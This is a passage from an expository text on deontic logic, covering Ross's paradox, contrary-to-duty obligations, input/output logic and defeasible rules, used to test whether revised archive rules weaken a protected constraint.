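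*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) defines consequence for whole sets. A formula follows from a set if it is true at every world, in every model, where the whole set is true. The checker then tests whether every norm in the old set follows from the new set. If the archive replaces its ban on disclosing sealed records with a ban on disclosing any record, the old norm follows by weakening. If it instead exempts auditors from the original ban, the old norm doesn't follow, because an auditor could disclose a sealed record in an ideal world.

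For unconditional obligations that people can fulfil together, we can delete the O's and check whether the contents of the new norms jointly imply the content of each old one, without using deontic logic. If they don't, some situation satisfies all the new contents and breaks an old one. In a model where that situation is the only ideal world, the new obligations hold and the old one does not.

Background facts can affect which obligations follow from others under a reformulation that Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson developed independently. Kanger adds a constant *d*, meaning "all normative demands are met", and defines O*p* as □(*d* → *p*), where □ means "necessarily". In Anderson's equivalent version, *p* is obligatory if its absence necessarily involves a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that weakening then applies to any necessary implication, not only logical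 ones. If scooters cannot exceed 50 km/h, an obligation to travel by scooter entails an obligation not to exceed 50 km/h.

Necessitation has the strange effect of making every logical truth obligatory, even if nobody has issued a norm. This is harmless for the checker because nobody can violate an obligation to make it rain or not rain, so adding or deleting such an obligation never changes what the rules forbid.

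### Ross's paradox

Anyone who posts a letter also posts it or burns it, so by weakening, an obligation to post the letter entails an obligation to post it or burn it. This sounds absurd, because one could fulfil the second obligation by burning the letter. Alf Ross, who later wrote about self-amending constitutions, raised this problem in 1941.

Ross's inference from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it" gives the right direction for comparing strength. Leaving the letter on the table breaks both norms, but burning it breaks only "post it", so "post it" is the stronger norm. If a revision replaces "post it or burn it" with "post it", the new norm entails the old one and the revision passes. The reverse revision fails, and burning the letter is the counterexample. A checker that rejected Ross's inference would report a loss in the first case even though the revision made no new conduct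 lawful.

Several replies to Ross support this use. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that logicians typically attribute his puzzle to the everyday understanding of "or", which suggests a free choice. Gabriel Uzquiano, in his online chapter on deontic logic, suggests reading O*p* as "what the norms require entails *p*". On that reading, the derived obligation describes a consequence of posting the letter and doesn't offer a choice between posting and burning it.

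Krister Segerberg's logic of commands blocks the paradox by separating what an authority has commanded from what would satisfy a command. Edgar Avendaño-Mejía and Yolanda Torres-Falcón defend it in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021), edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues. On this view, "post the letter or burn it" isn't in force merely because someone has commanded "post the letter", although posting it would satisfy both. A strength test needs only the account of satisfaction. But the separation matters if software shows users the derived norms, because a clerk who was told only "post the letter or burn it" might burn it.

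Weakening causes more serious problems when a duty presupposes wrongdoing. In Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If we write this as an obligation that Smith has been robbed *and* Jones helps him, weakening yields an obligation that Smith has been robbed. The same problem arises if an archive writes "the registrar must report the leak" as "it is obligatory that there is a leak and the registrar reports it". The leak would then be obligatory, which contradicts the ban on disclosure. To avoid this, the drafter has to make the leak a condition of the duty and not part of its content.

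### Conflicting duties entail everything

A contradiction in the revised rules can defeat the test. Suppose a revision deletes the ban on disclosing sealed records and leaves only two norms: the reading room must open on Mondays, and it must stay closed on Mondays. In SDL these norms contradict axiom D, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The new rules therefore entail that no one may disclose a sealed record, so the revision passes the test.

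Comparing violation sets gives the same result. Somebody breaks a norm whether or not the room opens on Monday, so every course of events is a violation and no counterexample can exist. The archive breaks the new rules every week, whether or not it discloses a sealed record, so nobody can comply with them any longer by keeping the record closed.

Dropping axiom D is not enough to solve this. People do promise one friend to come to a meeting and another to stay away, and a logic should be able to describe their situation without collapsing. But if obligations can be combined, O*p* and O¬*p* give O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*), and weakening then makes everything obligatory. Olszewski, Parent and Van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, call this *deontic explosion*. They point out that it survives even in logics that refuse to combine contradictory obligations, provided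 that those logics keep weakening. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Weaken O*p* to O(*p* ∨ *q*), where ∨ means "or" and *q* is anything at all.
2. Combine this with O¬*p*. The logic allows it because "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*" are compatible.
3. Since the two together imply *q*, weakening gives O*q*.

This problem led logicians to develop systems without weakening. A checker that used one of them would avoid the explosion, but it could fail to recognise a stricter rule as an adequate replacement for a laxer one. In Segerberg's system, conflicting commands still make every available action commanded, but they don't make false statements of fact provable. A checker that used this system would still give wrong results, because it tests what is commanded.

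A simpler remedy is to test the new rules for consistency before testing what they entail. The checker looks for a possible situation in which everyone complies with every norm. If it finds none, it should reject the revision or return it for repair, even if the revision passes the entailment test. Kanger's version of deontic logic includes a similar requirement, the axiom that it is possible to meet all normative demands.

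The consistency test must include the background facts. One norm might require the duty clerk to stay at the front desk until five, and another might require her to lock the strongroom in person at four. The two norms are consistent by themselves, but she can't obey both if the strongroom is in the basement. A checker will miss this conflict if its input leaves out the layout of the building.

The remedy is also incomplete when norms conflict only in some situations. Suppose the protected constraint forbids staff to show journalists any sealed file that a court has requested. A revision deletes the constraint and adds two norms about replies:

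- Staff must answer every court request on the day it arrives.
- Staff must wait a week before answering any request for a sealed file.

On most days everyone can comply with both norms, so the new rules pass an overall consistency test. But when a court requests a sealed file, staff break a norm whatever they do. Showing the file to a journalist then counts as a violation only because every possible action does, so the deleted constraint appears to be intact.

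Olszewski and colleagues distinguish several versions of the consistency requirement. The obligations may have to be consistent in the present situation, in at least one situation, in every possible situation, or in each situation stated as a condition of a norm. Checking only the stated conditions would miss the conflict over replies, because neither "a court requests the file" nor "the file is sealed" creates a conflict alone. To be safe, the checker has to determine whether staff can comply with all the new norms in every situation the protected constraint covers.

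This stricter test will flag many ordinary rule books. Some of the conflicts it finds are deliberate, because a designer may want users to stop and think about a dilemma. Olszewski and colleagues prove that, in the logics they study, adding obligations never makes an incoherent set coherent, so to restore coherence the editor has to remove a norm, narrow one, or decide which takes priority.

An inconsistent *old* rule set causes the opposite problem. If every course of events violated the old rules, any revision that makes compliance possible forbids less than they did, so a checker that compared whole rule sets would reject every repair. Comparing the new rules with a protected constraint avoids this, as long as that constraint is consistent.

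### Lost and added permissions

The tests so far compare only obligations and prohibitions. That is enough for negative permission, which Olszewski and colleagues call *weak permission*, because what the rules don't forbid changes only when the obligations change.

*Strong permission* needs a separate comparison. An act is strongly permitted if it follows from the obligations together with at most one express permission. The limit is one because permissions cannot always be combined. For example, Alice may be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to drink and drive.

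Suppose the archive's rules expressly permit patients to read their own records, and no other norm forbids it. A revision deletes the permission. The obligations haven't changed, so a checker that compares only obligations reports that the two versions are equivalent. Reading is still weakly permitted, but patients can no longer point to a rule that entitles them to it. SDL can't express this loss because it has a theorem that every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden, which leaves no room for acts the authority has never addressed. Broersen and colleagues also mention a forward-looking kind of permission that works like a constitutional right and limits what an authority can forbid in future. Deleting a permission of that kind would remove a barrier to a later ban.

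The checker can also miss added permissions. If the archive keeps the ban on disclosure and adds "auditors may disclose sealed records", the checker finds no weakening because the ban still entails itself. It can flag the conflict without information about which norm overrides the other. Makinson and van der Torre introduced a suitable test, which Olszewski and colleagues extend to other logics. Obligations are *cross-coherent* with permissions if there is no possible situation in which one thing is obligatory and something incompatible with it is strongly permitted. The auditors' permission fails this test. The test checks each permission separately, so permission to open a window and permission to close it don't count as a conflict.

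Permissions with "or" need care because they are weaker in SDL than in ordinary speech. A host who tells a guest "you may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" is normally permitting both options, which is called *free choice permission*. In SDL, P(*s* ∨ *g*), "*s* or *g* is permitted", requires only one ideal world in which the guest does one or the other, so one of the two could still be forbidden. Adding a principle that derives both P*p* and P*q* from P(*p* ∨ *q*) would make everything permitted if anything were, and nothing could be obligatory. SDL already allows the step from P*p* to P(*p* ∨ *q*) for any *q*, so the new principle would then give P*q*.

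A checker that uses SDL can miss real changes because SDL departs from ordinary usage. Suppose "staff may copy a record" is revised to "staff may copy or photograph a record." In SDL the old permission entails the new one, so the revision seems to permit nothing new, although readers would conclude that photography is now allowed. In the reverse revision, staff lose the right to photograph records, but the checker reports that their permission is intact. Splitting "may copy or photograph" into two separate permissions before the comparison avoids both errors.

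Permissions with "and" can't always be split this way. In an example that Olszewski and colleagues take from Fred Feldman, one medicine is safe only when taken with another. A patient may take both, but that doesn't mean she may take the first by itself. If the checker applies weakening to express permissions, it will count permission to take the first medicine as part of the old rule. It will then fail to flag a revision that drops the second medicine from the prescription.

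### Duties that apply after a violation

Many rule books specify what people must do once someone has broken a rule. Logicians call these secondary duties *contrary-to-duty obligations*. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how badly SDL handles them, using four sentences:

- Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
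- He doesn't go.

The sentences are compatible, and none follows from the others. If *g* stands for "Jones goes" and *t* for "he tells them", the first and last sentences become O*g* and ¬*g*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three ways to write the middle two, and each would also mislead a checker.

| Formulas for the conditional duties | Problem | Effect on a checker |
|---|---|---|
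| O(*g* → *t*) and ¬*g* → O¬*t* | O*t* and O¬*t* both follow. | The set entails everything, so any constraint seems to be protected. |
| O(*g* → *t*) and O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) already follows from O*g*. | Deleting the duty not to tell them seems to change nothing. |
| *g* → O*t* and ¬*g* → O¬*t* | *g* → O*t* already follows from ¬*g*. | Deleting the duty to tell them seems to change nothing. |

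In the middle row, O*g* also entails O(¬*g* → *t*), so a revision could reverse the secondary duty and still pass. Almost all deontic logicians now accept that no combination of a one-place O with the ordinary "if … then" can represent such a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions into families, including new operators, new conditionals, and logics that add actions or time.

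One solution replaces the division between ideal and non-ideal worlds with a ranking. O(*q* | *p*), "given *p*, *q* is obligatory", is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds among those where *p* holds. In Chisholm's case, the best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells his neighbours. The worlds where he goes without telling them rank second, those where he stays at home and doesn't tell them rank third, and those where he stays at home after telling them to expect him rank last. The best worlds where he stays at home are those where he hasn't told them, so his secondary duty holds.

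A checker can use the ranking to detect changes that don't affect the ideal. Suppose the archive forbids disclosing sealed records and requires staff to inform the patient if a disclosure happens. A revision deletes the duty to inform.

| What happens | Rank under the old rules | Rank under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Best | Best |
| Disclosure, and staff inform the patient | Second | Second |
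| Disclosure, and staff say nothing | Third | Second |

Deleting the duty to inform the patient after a disclosure leaves the ideal worlds unchanged, so a test on ideal worlds finds no difference. Comparing violation sets also misses the deletion. Every disclosure violates the ban, whether or not staff inform the patient, so the old and new rules have the same violation set. To detect the deletion, the checker must test what the rules require given a disclosure. The old rules entail O(inform | disclosure). The new rules don't, as the model in the right-hand column of the table proves. An authority that cares about what patients are owed after a disclosure should therefore list the duty to inform as part of the protected constraint and have the checker test it under the condition that a disclosure has happened.

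Some rules have several layers of secondary duties. In an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot that Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss, a holiday cottage must have no fence. If it has one, the fence must be white, and if it isn't white, it must be black. Deleting the requirement for black would not affect cottages with no fence or a white one, so the checker has to consider non-white fences specifically. In general, it needs a separate comparison for each level of violation.

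The wording of a secondary duty can also bring back the inconsistency problem. In James Forrester's *gentle murderer* example, a man must not kill, but if he does kill, he must kill gently. If he kills and the condition makes "kill gently" an actual obligation, weakening makes "kill" obligatory too, since nobody can kill gently without killing. This contradicts the ban. An archive would have the same problem with the rule "if staff disclose a sealed record, they must disclose it to the patient's doctor alone". Writing the duty as "they must not disclose it to anyone other than the patient's doctor" avoids the problem, because staff can satisfy it without disclosing anything.

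The ranking doesn't settle what someone must do once the facts are known. If Jones stays at home, that fact and his secondary duty imply, by *factual detachment*, that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. His duty to go implies, by *deontic detachment*, that he ought to tell them. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that accepting both kinds of detachment produces a conflict. A checker can compare the conditional duties in two rule sets without choosing between the two kinds, but staff who ask what they owe a patient after a leak has happened need factual detachment.

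## Conditional rules and input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents each conditional duty as a pair (*a*, *x*) instead of building it from the obligation operator O and "if … then". They compare the role of logic to that of a "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts before they go into the rule set and unpacks the obligations that come out.

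The simplest version has three steps:

1. Take the known facts, *A*, and add everything that follows from them. The result is Cn(*A*), the set of consequences of *A*.
2. Find every norm in the rule set *N* whose condition is in Cn(*A*), and collect what those norms require.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected requirements.

In symbols, out1(*N*, *A*) = Cn(*N*(Cn(*A*))). Suppose the archive's only norm is (the record is sealed, nobody discloses it), and a clerk knows that a record is sealed and fifty years old. The norm's condition is among the facts, so the output contains the obligation that nobody disclose the record, and weaker obligations that follow from it, such as that nobody disclose it on a Monday. The facts themselves don't become obligations, so the output doesn't require that the record be sealed.

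### Five rules and four systems

The same output has a second definition, which uses rules for deriving new pairs from old ones. Five rules matter here:

- **Strengthening the input (SI):** from (*a*, *x*) derive (*b*, *x*) if *b* implies *a*. A ban that applies to sealed records applies to sealed hospital records.
- **Weakening the output (WO):** from (*a*, *x*) derive (*a*, *y*) if *x* implies *y*. A duty to lock and label a box includes a duty to lock it.
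- **Conjunction (AND):** from (*a*, *x*) and (*a*, *y*) derive (*a*, *x* ∧ *y*).
- **Cases (OR):** from (*a*, *x*) and (*b*, *x*) derive (*a* ∨ *b*, *x*).
- **Chaining (CT):** from (*a*, *x*) and (*a* ∧ *x*, *y*) derive (*a*, *y*).

The first three rules define the system out1. Adding OR, CT or both gives three stronger systems. In *Abstract Normative Systems*, Colombo Tosatto, Boella and colleagues (2012) use regulations for a holiday cottage to distinguish the systems. The owner must have an identity card, anyone who isn't the owner must also have one, and anyone who has a card must carry it.

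| System | Rules | Duties when nobody knows whether she owns the cottage | Duties of a known owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| out1, "simple-minded" | SI, WO, AND | None | Have a card |
| out2, "basic" | The same and OR | Have a card | Have a card |
| out3, "reusable" | The same as out1 and CT | None | Have a card and carry it |
| out4, "basic reusable" | All five | Have a card and carry it | Have a card and carry it |

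The three stronger systems also have direct definitions, in which a set of formulas is *complete* if it settles every question consistently or contains every formula there is:

- out2(*N*, *A*) = ⋂{Cn(*N*(*V*)) | *A* ⊆ *V*, *V* complete}
- out3(*N*, *A*) = ⋂{Cn(*N*(*B*)) | *A* ⊆ *B* = Cn(*B*) ⊇ *N*(*B*)}
- out4(*N*, *A*) = ⋂{Cn(*N*(*V*)) | *A* ⊆ *V* ⊇ *N*(*V*), *V* complete}

The second system, out2, fills in the missing facts in every possible way, applies the norms to each result, and keeps only the obligations that appear in every case. The third system feeds each obligation back in as an input, as though someone had already fulfilled it, and repeats this until no new obligations appear. The fourth system does both.

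### Comparing two sets of pairs

Sun and Robaldo's *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* restates a theorem from 2000 that connects the two definitions. In each of the four systems, *x* is in the output for the fact *a* exactly when that system's inference rules derive the pair (*a*, *x*) from the rule set. A derivation may also use the trivial pair of two tautologies. The new rules are therefore at least as strong as the old ones exactly when every old pair is derivable from the new set, which a checker can test.

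A trustee might prefer to define the new rules as at least as strong if they require everything the old rules required, whatever the facts. The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose first that every old pair is derivable from the new set. Then anything derivable from the old pairs is also derivable from the new set, because we can replace each old pair in a derivation with its own derivation from the new set. By the theorem, the new rules therefore require whatever the old rules require given *a*. If there are several facts, we can join them with "and" into one formula.

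Now suppose the new output always includes the old output, and take any old pair (*a*, *x*). Given *a*, the old rules require *x*, so the new rules do too. By the theorem, (*a*, *x*) is therefore derivable from the new set.

The first definition needs only one check per old norm, whereas the second mentions every possible combination of facts. A failed check also provides a counterexample, because if (*a*, *x*) isn't derivable, the old rules required *x* in situation *a* and the new ones don't. To test only a protected constraint, the checker runs the same test on that constraint's pairs.

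The archive's auditor exemption fails this way in all four systems. The old pair is (sealed, no disclosure) and the new one is (sealed and requested by a non-auditor, no disclosure). Given only that the record is sealed, the new rule doesn't apply. Reasoning by cases doesn't help, because one of the cases is an auditor's request, which the new rule doesn't cover.

Differences in drafting alone do not affect the test's result. One norm that forbids both a fence and a dog is equivalent to two norms that forbid them separately, because WO splits the first and AND joins the other two. In all four systems, adding a norm never removes an obligation, so a revision that only adds norms always passes. The test therefore assumes, as the union of violation sets does, that no norm overrides another.

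### How the verdict depends on the system

The table lists four revisions that pass in one system and fail in another. Its last column shows the result of comparing violation sets.

| Old rule | New rules | out1 | out2 | out3 | out4 | Violation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one may disclose a file. | No one may disclose a living person's file. No one may disclose any other file. | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
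| Staff must lock up each new record. | Staff must catalogue each new record. Staff must lock up each new record that they have catalogued. | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Anyone who parks must pay. | Anyone who parks must get a ticket or a fine. Anyone with a ticket must pay. Anyone with a fine must pay. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| If a record is sealed, no one may disclose it. | If someone discloses a record, it must not be sealed. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

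The first revision replaces (⊤, *x*), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds, with (*a*, *x*) and (¬*a*, *x*). SI derives both new pairs from the old one. OR derives the old pair from the new ones, because "*a* or not *a*" always holds. The two versions are therefore equivalent in out2, but the new version is weaker in out1. The difference matters when nobody knows whether the person in the file is alive. A thoughtful clerk will keep the file closed, since the rules require that either way, but a program that looks up a date of death and finds the field empty may apply neither rule and release the file.

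The second revision has the form of CT, replacing (*a*, *y*) with (*a*, *x*) and (*a* ∧ *x*, *y*). In out3 the new rules are stronger than the old one, because staff must still lock up every new record and must now catalogue it as well. In out1 the old pair is no longer derivable. Strictly, the two versions are incomparable there, since cataloguing is a new duty, but the constraint on locking up records is still weaker. If the cataloguer is on leave for a month, new records sit uncatalogued on her desk, and out1 yields no duty to lock them up. The chained reading assumes that people do what they ought to do and derives their further duties from that.

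Steen's parking rules need both kinds of reasoning. A driver who parks ought to get a ticket or a fine, but nobody knows which. CT reaches "a ticket or a fine", and OR is then needed to derive that she must pay in either case.

No system accepts the fourth revision, although exactly the same events, disclosures of sealed records, violate both versions. Under the old rule, a clerk holding a sealed record must keep it closed. The new rule imposes no duty until someone has disclosed the record, and then it requires the record to be unsealed, which is probably the registrar's job. Violation sets don't capture this difference because they don't distinguish a rule's condition from its duty.

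Comparing violation sets is also an input/output test. Each of the four systems has a *throughput* version, which includes the input facts in the output. Makinson and van der Torre show that the throughput versions of out2 and out4 are both equivalent to classical logic, with every pair (*a*, *x*) treated as the plain conditional "if *a* then *x*". An event violates a norm exactly when it makes that conditional false, so the new violation set contains the old one exactly when every old pair is derivable from the new pairs under either of these throughput versions.

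The tests are therefore ordered by strictness. A revision that passes in out1 passes in every other system, because the others only add inference rules. A revision that fails on violation sets fails everywhere. For any other revision, the verdict depends on how people or machines will apply the rules. Parent and van der Torre's *Detachment in Normative Systems* raises the general question of which method suits which application. For a checker, the answer seems to depend mostly on the archive's own practice. If software applies a rule only when its condition is on file and never treats a duty as already done, out1 describes it. When nobody knows how the rules will be applied, out1 is the cautious choice, though it rejects some harmless redrafting.

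### Chaining after a violation

Comparing violation sets also failed to detect the deletion of the archive's duty to inform a patient after a disclosure. The pairwise test detects it without ranking worlds. The old pair is (disclosure, staff inform the patient), and the remaining rule is the ban on disclosure. Given a disclosure, this ban still yields "no disclosure", which doesn't imply that anyone informs the patient, so the old pair can't be derived in any of the four systems.

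In Chisholm's example, given that Jones stays at home, out1 gives the output that he ought to go and ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. He is already breaking the first duty, but here too the duties don't contradict each other. Steen points out that the same norms do produce a contradiction in out3 and out4. Chaining adds "Jones goes" to the input, which already contains the fact that he doesn't go. This inconsistent input implies the condition of every norm in the set, including the norm that he must tell them.

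A checker that allows chaining can therefore approve a real loss. Suppose the archive keeps its ban on disclosure but changes "if a record is disclosed, staff must inform the patient" to "if a record is *lost*, staff must inform the patient". The old duty is still derivable in out3:

1. SI turns the ban into (disclosure, no disclosure).
2. SI turns the new duty into (disclosure and no disclosure, staff inform the patient), because a contradiction implies anything, including that the record is lost.
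3. CT combines the two into (disclosure, staff inform the patient).

In out1 and out2 the third step isn't available, so the revision fails, as it should. A checker that needs chaining for ordinary duties could switch to out1 for every norm that applies after a violation.

Even out1 can produce an inconsistent output when a secondary duty conflicts with a primary one. In an example that Makinson and van der Torre adapt from Prakken and Sergot, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Given a dog, WO and SI yield a duty to have no fence, and the second norm yields a duty to have one. AND and WO then make everything obligatory. The output for a cottage without a dog is unaffected, but the checker should confirm that the new output given *a* is consistent before it accepts a derivation of (*a*, *x*).

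SI contributes to these problems, but Makinson and van der Torre consider dropping it too heavy-handed. They prefer to set some norms aside when the output would clash with the facts. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* instead replaces SI in out1 with a weaker rule. Without any SI, the checker would reject an obvious strengthening when comparing rule sets, because a ban on disclosing any record would no longer yield a ban on disclosing sealed ones.

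### Redundant norms

In 2010 van der Torre studied when a norm is *redundant*, meaning that deleting it changes no obligation in any situation. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues build their proof theory on this idea. For a simplified setting, where conditions and duties contain no "and" or "or", they prove that a condition-duty pair is derivable from a rule set exactly when adding it does not change the output for any set of facts.

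A norm is redundant if the other norms in the set derive it. In these systems, deleting a redundant norm leaves an equivalent rule set, and deleting any other norm leaves a weaker one. By the comparison test, the new rules are at least as strong as the old ones if each old norm would be redundant when added to the new set.

A norm can be redundant in one system but not in another. Adding "everyone must have an identity card" to the cottage regulations changes nothing in out2, because the separate rules for owners and non-owners already cover everyone. In out1, the new rule adds an obligation whenever ownership is unknown.

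Editors tidying a rule book should delete redundant norms one at a time. Steen models a court case with nine norms. The sixth and ninth are identical because two courts hold the same view and he lists it once for each. Each copy is redundant while the other remains, so an editor who marks both as redundant and then deletes both removes a norm that nothing else in the set replaces.

A redundant norm may also serve as a backup. If an archive bans disclosing sealed records and separately bans disclosing sealed hospital records, the second ban is redundant, and deleting it passes every test. If the trustees later repeal the general ban, hospital records lose their protection too, and the trustees may have forgotten that a separate rule once covered them. A checker that still lists the hospital rule as a protected constraint will flag the repeal.

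When a logic sets norms aside to avoid conflicts, a norm that is derivable from the others may not be redundant. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show that, in such a logic, adding a derivable norm to Chisholm's set can change the output.

### Computing and comparing outputs

The output of a rule set is infinite, because every obligation has infinitely many consequences. Steen solves this by computing a *basis*, which is a finite list of formulas that together imply exactly what is in the output. His program, *rio*, finds it by putting a series of questions to a SAT solver, a tool that decides whether a propositional formula can be true. The method differs by system:

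- **out1:** The program asks of each norm whether the facts imply its condition. The basis is the list of what the triggered norms require, and a set of *k* norms takes *k* questions.
- **out3:** The program adds those requirements to the facts and asks again about the norms it has not yet triggered, until a round triggers nothing new. In the worst case the number of questions grows with the square of *k*.
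- **out2:** The program looks for the smallest groups of norms of which at least one must apply. For each group, the basis gets a single formula that joins the requirements with "or".
- **out4:** The program first adds every norm to the facts as a plain conditional, then proceeds as for out2.

In out2, rules form a group when the facts guarantee that at least one of their conditions holds. Suppose an archive requires auditors to sign a register and contractors to have an escort, and a visitor with an unreadable badge is known to be one or the other. The facts trigger neither rule alone, but one of the two must apply, so she must sign or have an escort. To find such groups, Steen combines the facts with the denial of every rule's condition and searches for minimal contradictory subsets. In this example, the facts contradict "she is not an auditor" and "she is not a contractor" taken together,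 which identifies the pair of rules. There can be exponentially many of these subsets, so this step can be slow.

In the parking example, given that someone parks, *rio* returns a basis of two formulas for out4: "a ticket or a fine", and "pay".

To compare two rule sets for one set of facts, a checker computes both bases and tests whether the new one implies each formula in the old one. Any formula it doesn't imply is an obligation that the revision has removed, stated in a form that a trustee can read. Each basis applies to only one set of facts, so matching bases for one request don't guarantee a match for a request with different facts.

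To get a guarantee that covers all facts, the checker goes back to the pairwise test. For each old norm (*a*, *x*), it computes the new basis given *a* and tests whether that basis implies *x*. With 20 old norms and 20 new ones, this takes 21 questions per old norm in out1, or 420 in all, and at most 211 per old norm in out3, or 4,220 in all. *rio* can already run each of these tests if the user enters the new norms, gives *a* as the input and states *x* as a conjecture. Steen acknowledges that direct methods are faster when the user only wants a yes or no, so the basis is worth computing mainly when someone needs to see what changed.

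The checker has to add background facts again at the last step, when it works out what the basis implies. Entering them as inputs is not enough, because without throughput inputs are not carried into the output. For example, a duty to travel by scooter can replace a 50 km/h speed limit only if the checker can use the fact that no scooter goes faster. The checker should add only facts that nobody can change. If it also added the fact that a disclosure has happened, that fact would contradict the ban on disclosure, and every conclusion would follow.

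Steen's court example shows how easily a realistic set of norms produces a contradiction. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the European Court of Justice on a bond-buying programme. Steen's nine norms include a general duty of the German court to follow such rulings, a duty not to follow a ruling that exceeds the European court's powers, and each side's view of whether the ruling was methodically sound. Given the facts of the case, the out3 basis is "false", so the norms would fail the consistency check.

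The program handles only propositional logic, so a user has to spell out each case instead of writing one rule about every record and every reader. Steen has also not yet tested it extensively, partly because there are few benchmark problems and no rival programs to compare it with.

### Theories of norm change

A checker is used to judge a revision that somebody has already drafted, while a different body of work covers how to choose the revision. That work starts from the AGM theory of belief change, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson developed in the 1980s. In that theory, *contraction* means giving up a belief and as little else as possible. *Revision*, which has a narrower sense here than elsewhere in this subject, means adding a belief after giving up whatever contradicts it.

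Input/output logic defines what a set of norms entails, which allows the same operations on norms. The counterpart of contraction is *derogation*, which cuts back a set of rules until it no longer yields a certain norm. The counterpart of revision is *amendment*, which first derogates from whatever conflicts with the new norm and then adds that norm. Lawyers use "derogation" for a later act that limits the scope of an earlier law. A data protection statute that bans processing personal information, except with consent or under a contract, has a similar structure, because its general ban does not apply in the listed cases.

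Suppose the archive has two rules: records that name a patient must go into the strongroom, and no one may disclose a record that is in the strongroom. With chaining, they yield a ban on disclosing records that name a patient. The trustees want to remove that ban and keep everything else they can. They can delete either rule, and each deletion is as small as possible, so the theory needs some further ranking of the norms to decide between them.

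A checker needs only a protected constraint, not the ranking. If the constraint is that no one may disclose strongroom records, the trustees can delete the first rule but not the second. Derogation only removes norms, so its result is never stronger than the original, and the checker only has to decide whether the removal weakens the constraint.

The choice of what to delete can also depend on how the norms are drafted. If a single norm forbids both a fence and a dog, deleting it to lift the ban on dogs also lifts the ban on fences. If the two bans are separate norms, the ban on fences survives. Makinson and van der Torre raise the same worry about their own method of setting norms aside, and suspect that splitting every norm into its parts beforehand would be "hacking". The pairwise test avoids this problem because it treats the two drafts as equivalent.

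Critics of the AGM approach object that it leaves out time. A legislature can repeal a law from today or annul it as if it had never been in force, but simply removing a norm from a set doesn't distinguish the two. These critics use logics with dates and exceptions instead. The distinction also matters for a checker, because an annulment can excuse people who broke the rule last year, while a repeal normally doesn't.

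Considering possible changes also makes precise the idea that a permission can limit future bans. Sun and Robaldo give the example of a legal system that obliges people with a salary to pay tax and permits people over 18 to vote. These rules don't imply that someone with a salary may vote, since she might be 17. But a new norm forbidding people with a salary to vote would clash with the existing permission when applied to a salaried adult, so people with a salary are *dynamically* permitted to vote. If a revision deletes the permission for adults, the legislature can add the ban without a clash.

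## Added exceptions and narrower scope

In the four input/output systems, a revision that only adds norms always passes. Many rule books work differently. One section lays down a ban, a later section lists exceptions, and nobody edits the ban itself. The trustees of the archive could draft their auditor exemption in three ways:

- Condition draft: they rewrite the ban as "no one except an auditor may disclose a sealed record".
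- Override draft: they keep the ban and add "the ban on disclosure does not apply to auditors".
- Permission draft: they keep the ban, add "auditors may disclose sealed records", and state that this permission outranks the ban.

Each draft reduces the number of forbidden requests from six to four, but only the condition draft changes the ban's wording. The other two keep the old text and only add to the rule set, so anyone who searches the new rules for the protected constraint will still find it word for word.

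Reasoning is *monotonic* if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Classical logic is monotonic, but reasoning with rules that override each other is not. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) illustrates this with an example about table manners from the philosopher John Horty. A child told not to eat with her fingers can infer that she shouldn't eat asparagus with them. If her parents add "when you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers", she can no longer infer this, even though they haven't withdrawn the first rule.

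New facts can also remove a conclusion. A clerk who knows only that a record is sealed will apply the ban, then drop it on learning that the person is an auditor, because the rules make an exception for auditors. To find a weakening, the checker has to hold the facts fixed and look for prohibitions that disappear when the rules change.

### Deriving the archive's verdict

*Defeasible deontic logic* is a logic of obligation and permission in which one rule can defeat another. In the version that Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Deontic Meta-Rules*, present, a theory consists of facts, rules, and a priority relation that says which rule wins when two conflict. There are three kinds of rule:

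- A *strict rule* has no exceptions: all computing scientists are humans.
- A *defeasible rule* gives its conclusion unless a contrary rule stops it: computing scientists whose papers have been accepted travel to the conference.
- A *defeater* can only block a conclusion: in a pandemic, travel might be prohibited. This doesn't prove that anybody stays at home, but it stops us concluding that they travel.

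A rule is *applicable* if the reasoner has proved all its conditions, and *discarded* if the reasoner has refuted at least one. Refuting a condition can simply mean establishing that no fact or rule supports it. Proving an obligation then takes three steps:

1. Find an applicable defeasible rule that imposes the obligation.
2. List every rule that points the other way, including permissions and defeaters.
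3. For each rule on the list, show that it is discarded or that some applicable rule imposing the obligation outranks it.

Suppose an auditor wants to disclose a sealed record. Under the original rules, the ban applies and no rule conflicts with it, so she must not disclose the record. The permission draft adds a permission that applies to her and outranks the ban. No other prohibition outranks that permission, so step 3 fails and nothing forbids the disclosure. If a contractor wants to disclose the same record, the reasoner discards the permission because he isn't an auditor, and the ban holds.

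The auditor also has an express permission. The reasoner can prove one only if a permissive rule applies and each opposing prohibition is shown to be discarded or outranked. (The printed definition requires a rule that outranks the permission itself, which is presumably a slip.) The override draft is a defeater, so it lifts the ban without giving her an express permission.

### Changing only a priority

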